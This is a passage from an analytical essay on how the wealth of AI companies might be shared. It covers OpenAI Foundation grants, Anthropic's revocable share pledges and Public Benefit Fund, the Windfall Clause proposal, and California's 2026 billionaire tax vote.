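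The foundation made about $41 million in grants that year, to more than 200 organisations. This was 0.02% of its year-end assets, but the comparison is unfair because the foundation received its stake only in late October. The grants were about three times the $14 million it started with.

Its giving in 2026 is a better test. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reported in December that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million. That is a large increase, but $1 billion is 0.6% of the foundation's $167 billion in assets. A private foundation with the same assets would generally have to pay out more than $8 billion a year, though the OpenAI Foundation isn't classed as one.

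A new foundation needs time to hire staff and find good projects, and starting slowly is better than spending carelessly. But nothing in OpenAI's published plans obliges the foundation to speed up. In *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), the chair of both boards announced an initial commitment of $25 billion but set no deadline. If the foundation kept approving $1 billion every eight months, it would take nearly 17 years to reach that sum.

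The $25 billion is for curing diseases and protecting society against the risks of AI, not for replacing lost wages. In May 2026, a month after OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund, the foundation committed $250 million to help workers and communities cope with disruption from AI and to test new ways of sharing the gains, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*. This is the closest the foundation has come to addressing lost wages. It amounts to about $1.50 for each American worker, enough to pay for experiments but not to support people who lose their jobs.

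### Selling shares to the public

Most of the foundation's wealth is in shares of a private company, which are hard to turn into cash. A public offering would make that much easier. OpenAI, then valued at $852 billion, filed confidentially for one in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. In September Altman ruled out going public in 2026, telling Fortune that the company had a lot to do on safety first (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

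Investors have also become less eager to fund OpenAI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company hoped to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but cut the target to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion when interest fell short. The foundation's fortune could shrink as quickly as it grew, which is a reason for the foundation to sell some shares early.

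A listing would bring in more shareholders who want profits and might press the company to put less weight on its mission. But the foundation has an advantage over founders like Musk, who lose votes when they part with their shares. Its control comes from the Class N shares, so it could sell its entire 26% stake and still appoint the company's directors. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, that stake would be worth about $325 billion before any dilution. Selling a twentieth of it would raise about $16 billion, roughly 16 times the grants the foundation approved in those eight months of 2026.

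## Anthropic: pledged shares that can be withdrawn

No charity controls Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Seven people who had left OpenAI founded it in January 2021, and like OpenAI's business arm it is a public benefit corporation. It has promised to share its gains by giving away stock. The founders have pledged 80% of their shares. About half of the employees have pledged some of theirs, and the company adds to those gifts. In October 2026 the company also put 5% of its stock into a new Public Benefit Fund. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) quotes Anthropic as putting the total at "roughly 20%" of its shares.

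Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each, so the pledged shares now have a market price. The pledges don't draw on the roughly $117 billion that the company expected to keep from the sale, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

### The founders' 80%

*Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts each founder's stake at about 240 million shares, or 1.4% of the company before the sale. Together they own 1.69 billion shares, and 80% of those were worth about $112 billion at the offering price. Anthropic says the pledge dates from its founding.

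The company repeated the pledge in its S-1, which a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. But *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) points out that the same filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that aren't legally binding. The founders haven't decided when to give, how much at a time, or to whom. Any of them could reduce or drop their pledge without asking anyone. They could also keep it by moving the shares into private foundations or donor-advised funds, where the money might stay for decades.

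The founders can't freely dispose of their shares yet. Insiders usually agree to such a restriction, called a lockup, for a period after a listing. The founders' lockup lasts up to 365 days from 18 November 2026, though some of their shares may be released after about 180 days. They also sold few, if any, of their shares in the offering. Anthropic (2026) reports that existing holders sold 23.6 million shares. Even if the founders had sold all of those, they would have sold only 1.4% of what they own.

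Lichtenberg found that 4.6 million of the shares listed under co-founder Dario Amodei's name, worth about $400 million in late November, are already in donor-advised funds. Amodei can't take this gift back, but it is only about 2% of his original holding and may not have reached a working charity. He still votes those shares under an agreement with the funds.

A founder who kept the pledge in full would be left with about 48 million shares, worth roughly $4.2 billion. If the millionaire surveys are any guide, the loss would hardly affect the founder's happiness. Concern about rank shouldn't deter the founders much either, at least among the seven, because they hold nearly equal stakes and have pledged the same fraction. But this depends on all of them keeping the pledge. A founder who gave 80% while the other six gave nothing would have about a fifth as much as each of the others.

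### Employees' gifts and the company's match

Anthropic matches the shares its employees donate to charity, adding three for each share from longer-serving employees and one for each share from newer employees. So when a longer-serving employee donates 1,000 shares, charity receives 4,000. Employees decide whether to pledge and which charities to support, and the company sets the terms of the match.

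Nobody outside Anthropic knows exactly how much its employees have pledged. TechCrunch estimated $23 billion, plus $53 billion in matching shares, at a share price of about $95. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*, explains that the estimate starts from the filing, where Anthropic reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September. Employees would have pledged about 183 million shares if Anthropic matched every pledge three to one, or 550 million if it matched them all one to one. At the 23 November closing price of $87.64, those pledges would be worth between $16 billion and $48 billion.

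The match looks firmer than the founders' pledge. Anthropic has set the shares aside and already counts the programme as a cost, which came to $541 million in 2025, or about 4% of its operating expenses, according to Token Runner. Other shareholders bear that cost, since issuing 550 million new shares would dilute their stakes by about 3%. But if an employee doesn't give, charity loses the company's matching shares as well.

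An employee who can send four dollars to charity for each dollar given up has an unusually good reason to give, so we can infer little from the high participation about how generous the same people would be without the match. The programme does seem to work as a way of getting rich people to give money away, though, and other AI companies could copy it.

This money should also move before the founders' does. The employees' lockup ends within 180 days, by around the middle of May 2027. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, one of the donor-advised fund companies that Anthropic works with, expects them to give faster than earlier generations of donors did. He may be right, but his company makes its money from such accounts.

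### The Public Benefit Fund

The fund holds 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company at the end of June 2026, counting options and other claims that could turn into shares. New shares issued in the offering have since reduced the stake to about 4.6%, worth $74 billion at $87.64 a share. The fund's shares are Class N, which carry no votes at Anthropic, although the shares of that name at OpenAI carry control.

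The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Until Anthropic's board approves some other arrangement, the board decides who gets the money and may donate, transfer or sell the shares. According to the S-1, as quoted by Token Runner, the shares don't count as outstanding in Anthropic's accounts while its subsidiary holds them. In accounting terms, Anthropic hasn't parted with anything, and the gift happens only when the fund passes shares or money to someone else.

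OpenAI's foundation, by contrast, is a separate charity that owns its shares outright. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) defends the company's choice on grounds of flexibility. It says the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay "specific populations" directly, and its main example is workers whose jobs AI makes less secure. Few large donors have mentioned anything so close to replacing lost wages. But Anthropic has not said that the fund will make such payments, or in which countries.

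A private foundation of this size would generally have to pay out about $3.7 billion a year and publish its tax returns, but the fund doesn't have to do either. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, points out in AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) that the company therefore still makes the decisions and can choose how much to reveal. Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities and not to use its shares for lobbying or political giving, though Token Runner found the ban on political uses in the announcement but not in the S-1.

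The fund has announced no payments and no timetable, though it was only about a month old when the shares began trading. Canelakes lists smaller commitments that Anthropic has made from its own budget. It promised $50 million to a donor-advised fund for nonprofits around San Francisco, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter and two other local causes. It also promised $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million for a fellowship that sends early-career workers to help nonprofits use AI. The fellowship also introduces Anthropic's products to new users. Together, the three commitments total $400 million, about half of 1% of the value of the fund's shares.

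### How the fund could grow

The board may give the fund more shares as Anthropic's share price rises. Each step comes when the price reaches 50% above the previous milestone, and the starting point is the offering price. After n steps the milestone is

price = $83 × 1.5ⁿ

so the first step comes at $124.50. A brief spike wouldn't be enough. The closing price must have been above the milestone on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days, and so must the average over the ten days before the company issues the shares.

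At each step the board can issue up to two new shares to the fund for every 100 that already exist. The part of the company that belongs to everyone else, now about 95.4%, then shrinks by a factor of 1.02. If the company issued no other shares and the board always gave the full amount, the fund's part would be

fund's share = 1 − 0.954 / 1.02ⁿ

| Steps | Share price | Largest share the fund could hold | Value at that price |
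|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $83 | 4.6% | $70 billion |
| 1 | $124.50 | 6.5% | $151 billion |
| 2 | $186.75 | 8.3% | $297 billion |
| 3 | $280 | 10.1% | $552 billion |
| 5 | $630 | 13.6% | $1.7 trillion |
| 11 | $7,179 | 23.3% | $38 trillion |

The rule suits a windfall because the public's part grows as the company does. It also costs shareholders little at any one time. Someone whose $100 of stock had grown to $150 would lose about $3 when the fund received its new shares, equivalent to a 6% levy on the gain.

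OpenAI's old profit cap would have shared far more in a windfall. But Anthropic's first step could come within a year and requires only a 50% rise in the share price, whereas OpenAI's warrant pays nothing before 2040. However, the OpenAI Foundation already holds 26% of OpenAI, and its warrant is a right it owns. Every step of Anthropic's plan is at the board's discretion, so its fund has no right to the extra shares, and the board could skip every step to please investors without breaking any promise.

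### Giving away shares and keeping the votes

Unlike most founders, Anthropic's founders can give away shares without giving away votes. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. A company that the seven founders belong to holds the share, which earns no profits.

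Each founder keeps a say over the Class F share by holding at least 2% of the ordinary voting shares they had at the offering. As Sataua notes, a founder could give away 98% of that stake and still help decide how the majority of votes are cast. If all seven gave away 80% of their stakes, they would together own less than 2% of Anthropic and keep just over half of the general votes.

This removes one of the best excuses for not giving. An Anthropic founder can't say, as Elon Musk can about Tesla, that donating shares would weaken their hold on the company. It also means that the founders' pledge, which covers most of their profits, wouldn't give the public any of their power.

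The founders' control is limited, however, because a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect and remove a majority of the board's directors. The trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. Since the board decides what the fund pays out and whether it grows, the trust indirectly has more influence over the fund than the founders have through their votes. This is a better safeguard than a board of large shareholders, because trustees with no shares lose nothing when the fund gives shares away.

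The trust's strength depends on who opposes it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, and that the trust will have real control of Anthropic only once enough founders have left. Employees hold special shares that vote on a few such matters. An alliance like the one that brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI would therefore have a legal way to overrule the trust at Anthropic. The trust is weakest as a check when founders and employees agree, and both groups own a great deal of stock.

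The people who might benefit have no vote. No state attorney general acts for them either, because Anthropic was never a charity. Its directors, like OpenAI's, have a duty to balance profit against the mission, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue them for failing to do so. At a listed company, shareholders need about $2 million of stock to sue.

### What the promises are worth

The table shows each promise's value at $87.64 a share, divided among the world's 8.2 billion people and, separately, among the 340 million people in the United States. The employee figures are based on TechCrunch's estimate.

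| | Value | For each person in the world | For each American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' 80% | $118 billion | $14 | $348 |
| Employees' pledges | $21 billion | $3 | $62 |
| Company match | $49 billion | $6 | $144 |
| Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | $9 | $218 |
| Total | $262 billion | $32 | $772 |

These are one-off sums. If the money went into foundations that paid out 5% a year, each person in the world would get $1.60 a year, a tiny amount even though this is one of the largest charitable promises ever made. If donors instead divided the whole sum among the 700 million poorest people, each would get $375, about half a year's income for someone living on just under $2 a day.

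The pledged shares are more impressive as a fraction of Anthropic, about 16%, than as a sum. If the owners of every AI company made and kept similar promises, they would give four times the 4% that the optimistic argument requires of owners who receive half of the world's income. But the founders own only about 9% of Anthropic, and most of the investors who own the rest have promised nothing. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, early investors who fund the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, are an exception. According to Pollard, they moved their whole stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it.

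In a blog post that circulated widely in May 2026, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that AI fortunes together could add at least $37 billion a year to giving. Pollard calls this napkin math. The estimate is based on the valuations of the leading American AI firms and the philanthropy their owners intend, so it depends on the valuations holding and the owners following through.

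Her figure is reachable on those assumptions. Anthropic's $262 billion and the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion add up to $429 billion, and paying out 8.6% of that each year would provide $37 billion. The foundations of the early Giving Pledge signers pay out at a slightly higher rate, but the OpenAI Foundation has been approving grants at less than 1% a year. An extra $37 billion would raise American giving by 6% from its 2025 level of $617 billion. It would also equal about 0.03% of world output, or $4.50 a person. That much money would help a malaria charity a great deal but would do very little for a country where millions of people have lost their wages.

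### Should anyone rely on them?

The founders promised the money before they had it. In experiments, people grow more attached to money once they think they have earned it, so a pledge from 2021 is probably more reliable than one made today. At least two of the founders were interested in giving long before Anthropic existed. In 2010, Dario Amodei wrote a guest post for the charity evaluator GiveWell about his donation for the previous year. Jared Kaplan recalls that he and Amodei spent a car journey discussing which causes did the most good when they were doctoral students. The post is better evidence because Amodei wrote it when he had no fortune to defend, whereas Kaplan told his story in 2025. Among signers of the Giving Pledge, the biggest donors had also started giving before they signed.

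Investors have less reason to fight the founders' 80% pledge than they had to fight OpenAI's profit cap, because a founder who gives away personal shares doesn't reduce anyone else's return. This reasoning doesn't apply to the match or the fund, which dilute every shareholder.

Sceptics can answer that most signers of the Giving Pledge also meant well, but that few of those still living have given away half their wealth. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, tells Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", although he expects AI donors to feel more urgency. The billionaires who signed in 2010 have so far given 16% of their wealth. If Anthropic's founders gave only that share, charity would receive about $24 billion from them instead of $118 billion.

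A founder could give shares irrevocably to a foundation and choose the causes later, as Amodei has done with a small part of his stake. The founders might say that they need the freedom to change their minds because nobody knows which causes will matter most in ten years. That is a good reason not to name the charities now, but it doesn't explain why the pledge has to be revocable. Until the other founders make similar gifts, they are asking the public to trust that wealth and power won't change them.

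The value of the pledges also depends heavily on one share price. About 3 billion shares are pledged, so each $1 fall in the price takes $3 billion off the total. The stock fell from $111.50 at the open on 19 November to $87.64 at the close two trading days later, which cut the value of the pledges by $71 billion. The shares would also be hard to sell, because there are 2.7 times as many of them as Anthropic sold in its public offering, and donors who sold quickly could push the price down for one another. Selling slowly avoids this but leaves the charities exposed to price changes for longer.

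The link to the share price is useful if Anthropic's AI replaces a great many workers and makes the company enormously valuable, because the pledged shares will then be worth most when people most need help. But if a competitor's AI replaces the workers, Anthropic's shares could fall when the need is rising. Workers would therefore be safer if they held a small claim on every AI company instead of relying on a large promise from one.

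Anthropic's donors would probably choose different recipients from the universities and museums that usually receive large American gifts. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, notes that the founders and some employees have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it does the most good. That makes gifts to poor people abroad more likely. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months preparing to grow, and has raised money to supply many more recipients with the phones they need to receive payments. The movement also favours research on AI safety and animal welfare, which may be very valuable but doesn't give people money to live on.

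Its priorities have already drawn political criticism. Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, attacked Amodei for writing in the 2010 post that an adult's death is "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse" than an infant's. Anyone who gives away money on this scale has to make such comparisons, even if they never state them. Many people will disagree with the founders' choices but cannot overrule them.

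Amodei has warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", and he argues for both taxing AI wealth and giving it away. The founders will soon be able to show how much of their own wealth they will give away. Some of their shares should be released from the lockup around May 2027, and by 18 November 2027 the lockup will no longer be a reason for any of them to delay giving.

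## The Windfall Clause and more binding ways to share

Anthropic's founders can drop their pledges whenever they like, and its board never has to add a share to the Public Benefit Fund. A contract would be harder to escape. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed in *The Windfall Clause* that AI companies sign one before anybody knows which of them will win. A signer would promise to donate part of its profits if they ever became enormous compared with the world economy, and would owe little or nothing otherwise. The proposal came from a research centre at Oxford, and OpenAI helped fund it. O'Keefe and colleagues say they aren't very confident that companies should adopt the clause, only that it deserves a closer look.

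### Why a company might sign early

Promising to share a fortune costs little while the fortune is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. Under their suggested rates, it would then owe $488 billion a year. They reduce the cost by 10% for every year the company has to wait before paying, which gives

expected cost = 1% × $488 billion × (0.9⁴¹ + 0.9⁴² + …) = $649 million

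That single sum covers all future payments. It is about 60% more than the most generous American company gave to charity in 2015.

The company would start to benefit as soon as it signed, decades before any large payment. Customers might think better of it, and researchers who care about the effects of their work might be more eager to join. Governments might be less inclined to tax it heavily or seize it.

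The bargain gets worse for the company as AI improves. If it had a 10% chance of the same profits starting in ten years, the expected cost under the same formula would be about $170 billion, roughly 260 times as much. O'Keefe and colleagues foresaw this and called their project time-sensitive. Leading AI companies now talk as though their odds are closer to this second case than to the first.

### How much a signer would pay

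The suggested rates work like income tax brackets. A company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. Each rate applies only to the profits inside its bracket, so a company always keeps more when it earns more.

With gross world product rounded to $100 trillion, a company with $5 trillion in profits pays nothing on the first $100 billion, $9 billion on the next $900 billion, and $800 billion on the remaining $4 trillion. The table shows the results for this company and three others.

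| Profit as a share of gross world product | Profit | Yearly payment | Share of profit paid | Payment per person in the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $50 billion | $0 | 0% | $0 |
| 0.5% | $500 billion | $4 billion | 0.8% | $0.49 |
| 5% | $5 trillion | $809 billion | 16% | $99 |
| 20% | $20 trillion | $6.8 trillion | 34% | $830 |

A single company that signed the clause would provide the 2% of world income in Scott Alexander's argument once its profits passed about 10.4% of gross world product. The clause's rates suit a future in which one company wins nearly everything, and would raise little if competition spread the profits around. If ten companies each earned 0.9% of gross world product, they would pay $80 billion between them, while one company with the same total profits would pay $1.6 trillion.

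In 2018 Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was the only company above the first threshold. Apple, the most profitable technology company, earned about 0.06% of gross world product. At least two technology companies have passed the threshold since. The International Monetary Fund estimated world output for 2025 at about $117 trillion, so the threshold was about $117 billion. Apple made about $133 billion before tax in its 2025 financial year and Microsoft about $124 billion. If they had signed, Apple would have owed roughly $160 million and Microsoft $70 million. Most of those profits didn't come from AI, but the suggested rates apply to all of a company's profits. OpenAI and Anthropic are far below the threshold.

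O'Keefe and colleagues included these small early payments to give the recipients practice at handling the money. A company that had been paying for years would also find it harder to argue that it had never meant the contract to be binding.

### Who would receive the money

The company would sign its contract with a separate body that distributes the money. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three such bodies. The first is a fund whose expert managers look for the projects anywhere in the world that do the most good per dollar. The second is a trust that has everyone alive as an equal beneficiary and could simply send them cash. The third would pay teams to use AI on the United Nations' development goals, such as ending hunger.

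"The Windfall Clause" leans against spending all the money on cash transfers. The charity evaluator GiveWell had found that preventing malaria does more good per dollar than giving cash. But someone in a rich country who has lost a job to AI would get nothing from a malaria programme, so which body distributes the money matters as much to them as the rates at which firms contribute.

All three bodies would need someone to watch them, since usually only a state attorney general can sue a charity's managers for misusing its money. O'Keefe and colleagues borrow a remedy from the law professor Geoffrey Manne, in which the charity's founding documents give an outside party the right to inspect its work and sue its managers.

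### Can directors lawfully promise so much?

Company directors must act in the company's interests, and a shareholder might object that giving away a third of its profits doesn't serve those interests. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Delaware courts rarely second-guess business decisions, but they expect corporate gifts to be reasonable. As a guide, they use the limit on the tax deduction for company donations, which is 10% of taxable income. The companies in the last two rows of the table above would exceed that limit.

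The defence is that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the promise to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million. He made more than $5.3 billion when he exercised them. Nobody could have known in 2005 how much the options would be worth, even though in hindsight they look like absurd pay for running a small start-up.

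Shareholders would generally have three years after the signing to sue. After that, O'Keefe and colleagues think a court would be very unlikely to block payments that an innocent charity had a contractual right to receive. So a clause signed early should be fairly safe by the time the money arrives. Directors who signed today might have a harder time defending the clause, because $170 billion is much harder to justify as a reasonable gift than $649 million. No court has ruled on a contract like this.

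### Would rivals join, and would they stay?

A company might refuse to sign a windfall clause for fear of putting itself at a disadvantage to rivals that hadn't signed. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) avoids this problem by having the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, much like a joint pledge among billionaires. It then uses a mathematical model to examine whether all the companies would want to sign.

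In the model, companies race to build transformative AI. Each can go faster by taking less care, and a careless winner may cause a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. Set the value of winning safely at 1. In the main example there are two companies, and each values a safe win by its rival at 0.5. With an even chance of winning, a company can expect 0.75 if nothing goes wrong. But competition leads them to cut corners, and the risk of disaster comes to 23%, so each company's prospects are really worth

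0.75 × 0.77 = 0.58

Suppose both companies pledge the whole windfall to good causes. The winner then gets nothing that the loser doesn't, so neither has a reason to cut corners and the risk of disaster falls to zero. Whoever wins, each company gets the value it places on seeing the money do good. Both are better off signing if they value a donated dollar more than 0.58 times as much as a dollar they keep. With five competitors, the race is more dangerous, and the threshold falls to 0.33 under the same formulas.

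Bova and colleagues also conclude that companies would rarely want to leave the clause after learning who was ahead, but their own formulas suggest otherwise for the two-company example. A company with a big lead can be careful even without the clause, so the clause costs it money and adds little safety. If the leader values donations at 0.6, it would do better without the clause in about 72% of races. With ten companies, the leader is usually less far ahead, and the figure drops to about 20%.

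The clause therefore looks most stable in a close race among many companies, which is also when it is hardest to get every company to sign. The model assumes that the winner pays, but in a race with a clear leader, the contract would have to bind the company most likely to owe the money, even against its wishes.

### Ways out of the contract

A company with trillions of dollars at stake would look for loopholes. It could book its profits in a subsidiary that never signed the clause, so O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent company and count the whole group's profits. Paying everything out to shareholders first would be illegal, because a company must set aside what it owes before it pays dividends. Selling the AI to an outsider wouldn't help much either, since the sale price would count as profit.

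Companies can control their reported profit more easily than these replies suggest. A company can spend its income on research and computing power for years, as OpenAI told its investors it might, and owe nothing while it becomes extremely valuable. O'Keefe and colleagues consider basing payments on the company's market value instead. Shareholders would resist attempts to lower that value, but under this arrangement the company could owe money in a year when it made a loss.

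The contract also binds only the company that signs it, so the company's best researchers can leave and start another that isn't bound. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start their company, which owes nothing to OpenAI's nonprofit.

Enforcement is the hardest problem. A company that owed large sums would, almost by definition, be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. It could outspend anyone in court or put pressure on judges and lawmakers. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing a country with strong courts, making the company pay the recipients' legal fees, and giving the recipients any AI that would help the company in a lawsuit, though the last idea relies on the company to hand over the AI. They admit they can't solve the problem. Still, a company able to defy a court could also defy a tax office, so the enforcement problem is a weak reason to prefer taxes to the clause.

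Investors might prefer a company that hadn't signed the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues would let signers pay in non-voting shares instead of cash, and let new investors buy shares with a prior claim on the profits, which protects those investors by leaving less for the charity. The end of OpenAI's profit cap shows how much pressure investors can apply when a company needs their money.

No major AI company is publicly known to have signed a windfall clause since 2020. The closest thing to one is the OpenAI Foundation's warrant. It resembles a version O'Keefe and colleagues discuss, in which a charity receives new shares once the company's value passes a set level. Anthropic's plan for enlarging its fund is similar but optional. Companies seem willing to share more as they grow richer, provided they don't have to commit to a published rate.

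### Which promises are hardest to undo?

Apart from signing a contract, owners could give shares away for good, and governments could tax the gains or spread ownership of the companies.

| Design | Who could undo it | How much control the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Revocable pledge | The donor, at any time | None |
| Windfall Clause | A company that hides its profits or defies the courts | None over the company |
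| Irrevocable gift of shares | Nobody, though trustees may spend the money slowly or badly | Only what the trustees choose to use on its behalf |
| Tax on AI profits or wealth | A later government, or owners who move abroad | Elected politicians decide the rate and the spending |
| Public fund that owns shares | A later government that sells the shares or diverts the income | The government votes as a shareholder |
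| Shares for every citizen | The citizens themselves, by selling | Citizens vote as shareholders |

An irrevocable gift of shares is the most binding commitment an owner can make alone, because it needs no future decision by the donor and doesn't depend on how anyone measures profit. But it only works as intended if the people who control the shares are independent. OpenAI's foundation owns its stake outright, yet nearly the same people run the foundation and the company.

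In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) point out that a shareholder collects dividends wherever a company moves, while a government can tax the company only where it has authority. If AI profits came to half of world income and companies paid them all out, a 4% public stake would bring in the 2% of world income that Alexander's argument needs. But a minority shareholder can't make a company pay dividends, so the public might have to sell shares to get the money.

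Buying a tenth of OpenAI and a tenth of Anthropic would cost about $285 billion at recent valuations, or $840 for every American. O'Keefe and colleagues add that company boards often have defences against a buyer who acquires more than 10% to 15% of the shares. If the American government seized shares instead, it would have to pay fair compensation. The price will rise if the companies succeed, so waiting to find out whether a public stake is necessary could make it unaffordable.

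Giving shares directly to citizens makes it harder for a future government to take the income away, but people can lose their shares by selling them. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the early 1990s. Many sold them cheaply, and within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled much of the country's industry. Trammell and Ho mention that a government could restrict sales, though this would leave people less free to use what they own.

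### Control as the dividing line

Trammell and Ho rank plans for sharing AI wealth by how much control citizens get over the capital that produces it. Philanthropy gives them the least. A universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, ranks next. Citizens get more control from a public fund that owns shares, and more still from owning shares themselves. They would have the most control if each of them owned some machines with a device for shutting them down. Trammell and Ho admit that these "kill switches" may sound cartoonish and would carry immense risks. They include the idea because the ability to switch off machines would replace the power workers now have to strike.

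They rank plans by control because of the worry that a government might stop paying people whose work it no longer needs. But they think this worry may be too fatalistic, since rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose labour has little market value.

Trammell and Ho also describe how philanthropy could, in theory, last indefinitely. Owners need one another's cooperation, and each might cooperate only with owners who gave something to everybody else every year, so anyone who stopped giving would lose their partners. They think a shock, or a new deal among the owners, could end this arrangement, and they know of nobody who proposes relying on it. Alexander's argument comes close to proposing this, although he counts redistribution by governments as well as charity.

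AI leaders have proposed measures further along this ranking. According to Axios, OpenAI called in April 2026 for a public wealth fund, taxes on automated labour and on the returns from AI, and a four-day working week. Sam Altman now favours "universal basic compute", which would give people access to AI's productive power instead of a fixed payment. People could use that access to earn money, but whoever owned the data centres would still control the supply.

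Dario Amodei appealed to self-interest in a January 2026 essay. Axios quotes him telling billionaires that if they don't back a good tax on AI wealth, "they'll inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob". Britain's elites accepted reform in 1832 for a similar reason. The argument works only while owners expect the bad version to pass if they don't act, and they had less reason to expect that after California voted in November.

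### What happened in California

California's Proposition 40 would have charged people worth more than $1 billion a one-time tax of 5% of their wealth. A health workers' union proposed it to make up for cuts in federal funding, and about 90% of the money would have gone to health care. State analysts expected it to raise tens of billions of dollars. It would have applied to billionaires living in California on 1 January 2026, so that they couldn't avoid it by leaving before the vote. The California Budget & Policy Center's *Billionaire Tax Explained* warned that this rule would probably be challenged in court.

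Wealthy opponents put $378.4 million into defeating the tax and promoting rival measures, while its supporters raised $33.5 million, according to *Silicon Valley’s richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one to kill* (Hong, 2026). Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave about $102 million. His fortune is around $270 billion, according to *A Google co-founder is spending $100 million to defeat California’s wealth tax* (Wright and Duffy, 2026). A 5 per cent tax on that would be $13.5 billion, so even an owner without strong views on taxes could expect to come out ahead financially if spending as much as Brin did raised the chance of defeating the tax by about 0.8 of a percentage point.

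ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026) reports that Brin and his co-founder Larry Page also began cutting ties with California. Zuckerberg said he would stay for eight years and arranged for Meta to help him pay the tax without losing his stake in the company, so he seems to have been more willing to give up money than shares.

Voters rejected the tax by 52.8% to 47.2% in the count Hong gives. They also narrowly passed Proposition 42, which bans the state from taxing people's financial assets in future. ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback despite big wins* (2026) explains that lawmakers can't override the ban, and only another public vote can remove it. The main committee funded by Brin supported Proposition 42. Some of the richest people in technology therefore paid for a limit on taxes that is harder to undo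 than AI founders' own pledges, which are revocable.

The tax lost for reasons besides money. Governor Gavin Newsom opposed it, as did the California Medical Association and Planned Parenthood. Critics feared that billionaires would move away and stop paying income tax, on which the state relies heavily. The union offered in June to cut the rate to 2%, but Newsom's office still called the plan flawed. Newsom says he would support a national minimum tax on billionaires, which they couldn't avoid by moving to Texas. Since the opponents had much more money and many prominent allies, the narrow result suggests that a better-designed tax could pass.

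Voters in three states backed other taxes on high earners in 2026. Washington upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, Colorado adopted higher rates for high earners, and California extended a tax on incomes above $371,000. But these are income taxes, and they would miss most of an AI fortune, because a founder whose shares rise by $50 billion has no taxable income from them until he sells.

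The vote shows that owners who promise to share may still spend heavily to stop other people from deciding how much they share. But fighting this tax doesn't prove that an owner would refuse to give. The Dutch millionaires were more generous when the recipients had no power to refuse.

### Does giving crowd out taxes?

Voluntary action has advantages over legislation. Anthropic's board put shares worth $74 billion into a fund without asking voters, while Californians argued over a tax for most of a year and ended up with a ban on similar taxes. Companies have also kept some such promises. Google announced before its 2004 listing that it would give its foundation about 1% of its shares and profits, and O'Keefe and colleagues report that it followed through the next year.

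Donated money can reach people abroad more easily than tax revenue can. Suppose an American company made $5 trillion in profit. The 21% federal corporate tax would raise about $1 trillion. If the government spent its traditional 1% or so on foreign aid, around $10 billion of that would reach people abroad. The same company would owe $809 billion under the clause, and the recipients could spend all of it in poor countries. A global tax could do the same, but O'Keefe and colleagues don't think one is politically feasible.

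Signing a contract early also avoids a later political fight. An AI company that already had its windfall could spend far more than $378 million to defeat a tax on that money. With the clause already in force, the company would have to break a contract, rather than win a campaign, to avoid sharing.

Corporate giving could weaken the demand for taxes. O'Keefe and colleagues say they support taxation and don't want the clause to replace it. Yet they list protection from excessive taxes and nationalisation among the benefits to signers, and they suggest that a company would get more credit for donating money than for paying the same amount in tax. A government that accepted this reasoning might decide against higher taxes or nationalisation, then find out too late that the clause had a loophole.

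"The Windfall Clause" describes an old example of a company offering to share its profits in the hope of protecting the rest. Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from selling uranium for the atomic bomb. It grew worried about criticism and nationalisation, and in 1946 it offered the colonial government money for social welfare. The governor refused because accepting would have drawn attention to how large the profits were, which he thought might make people ask for more.

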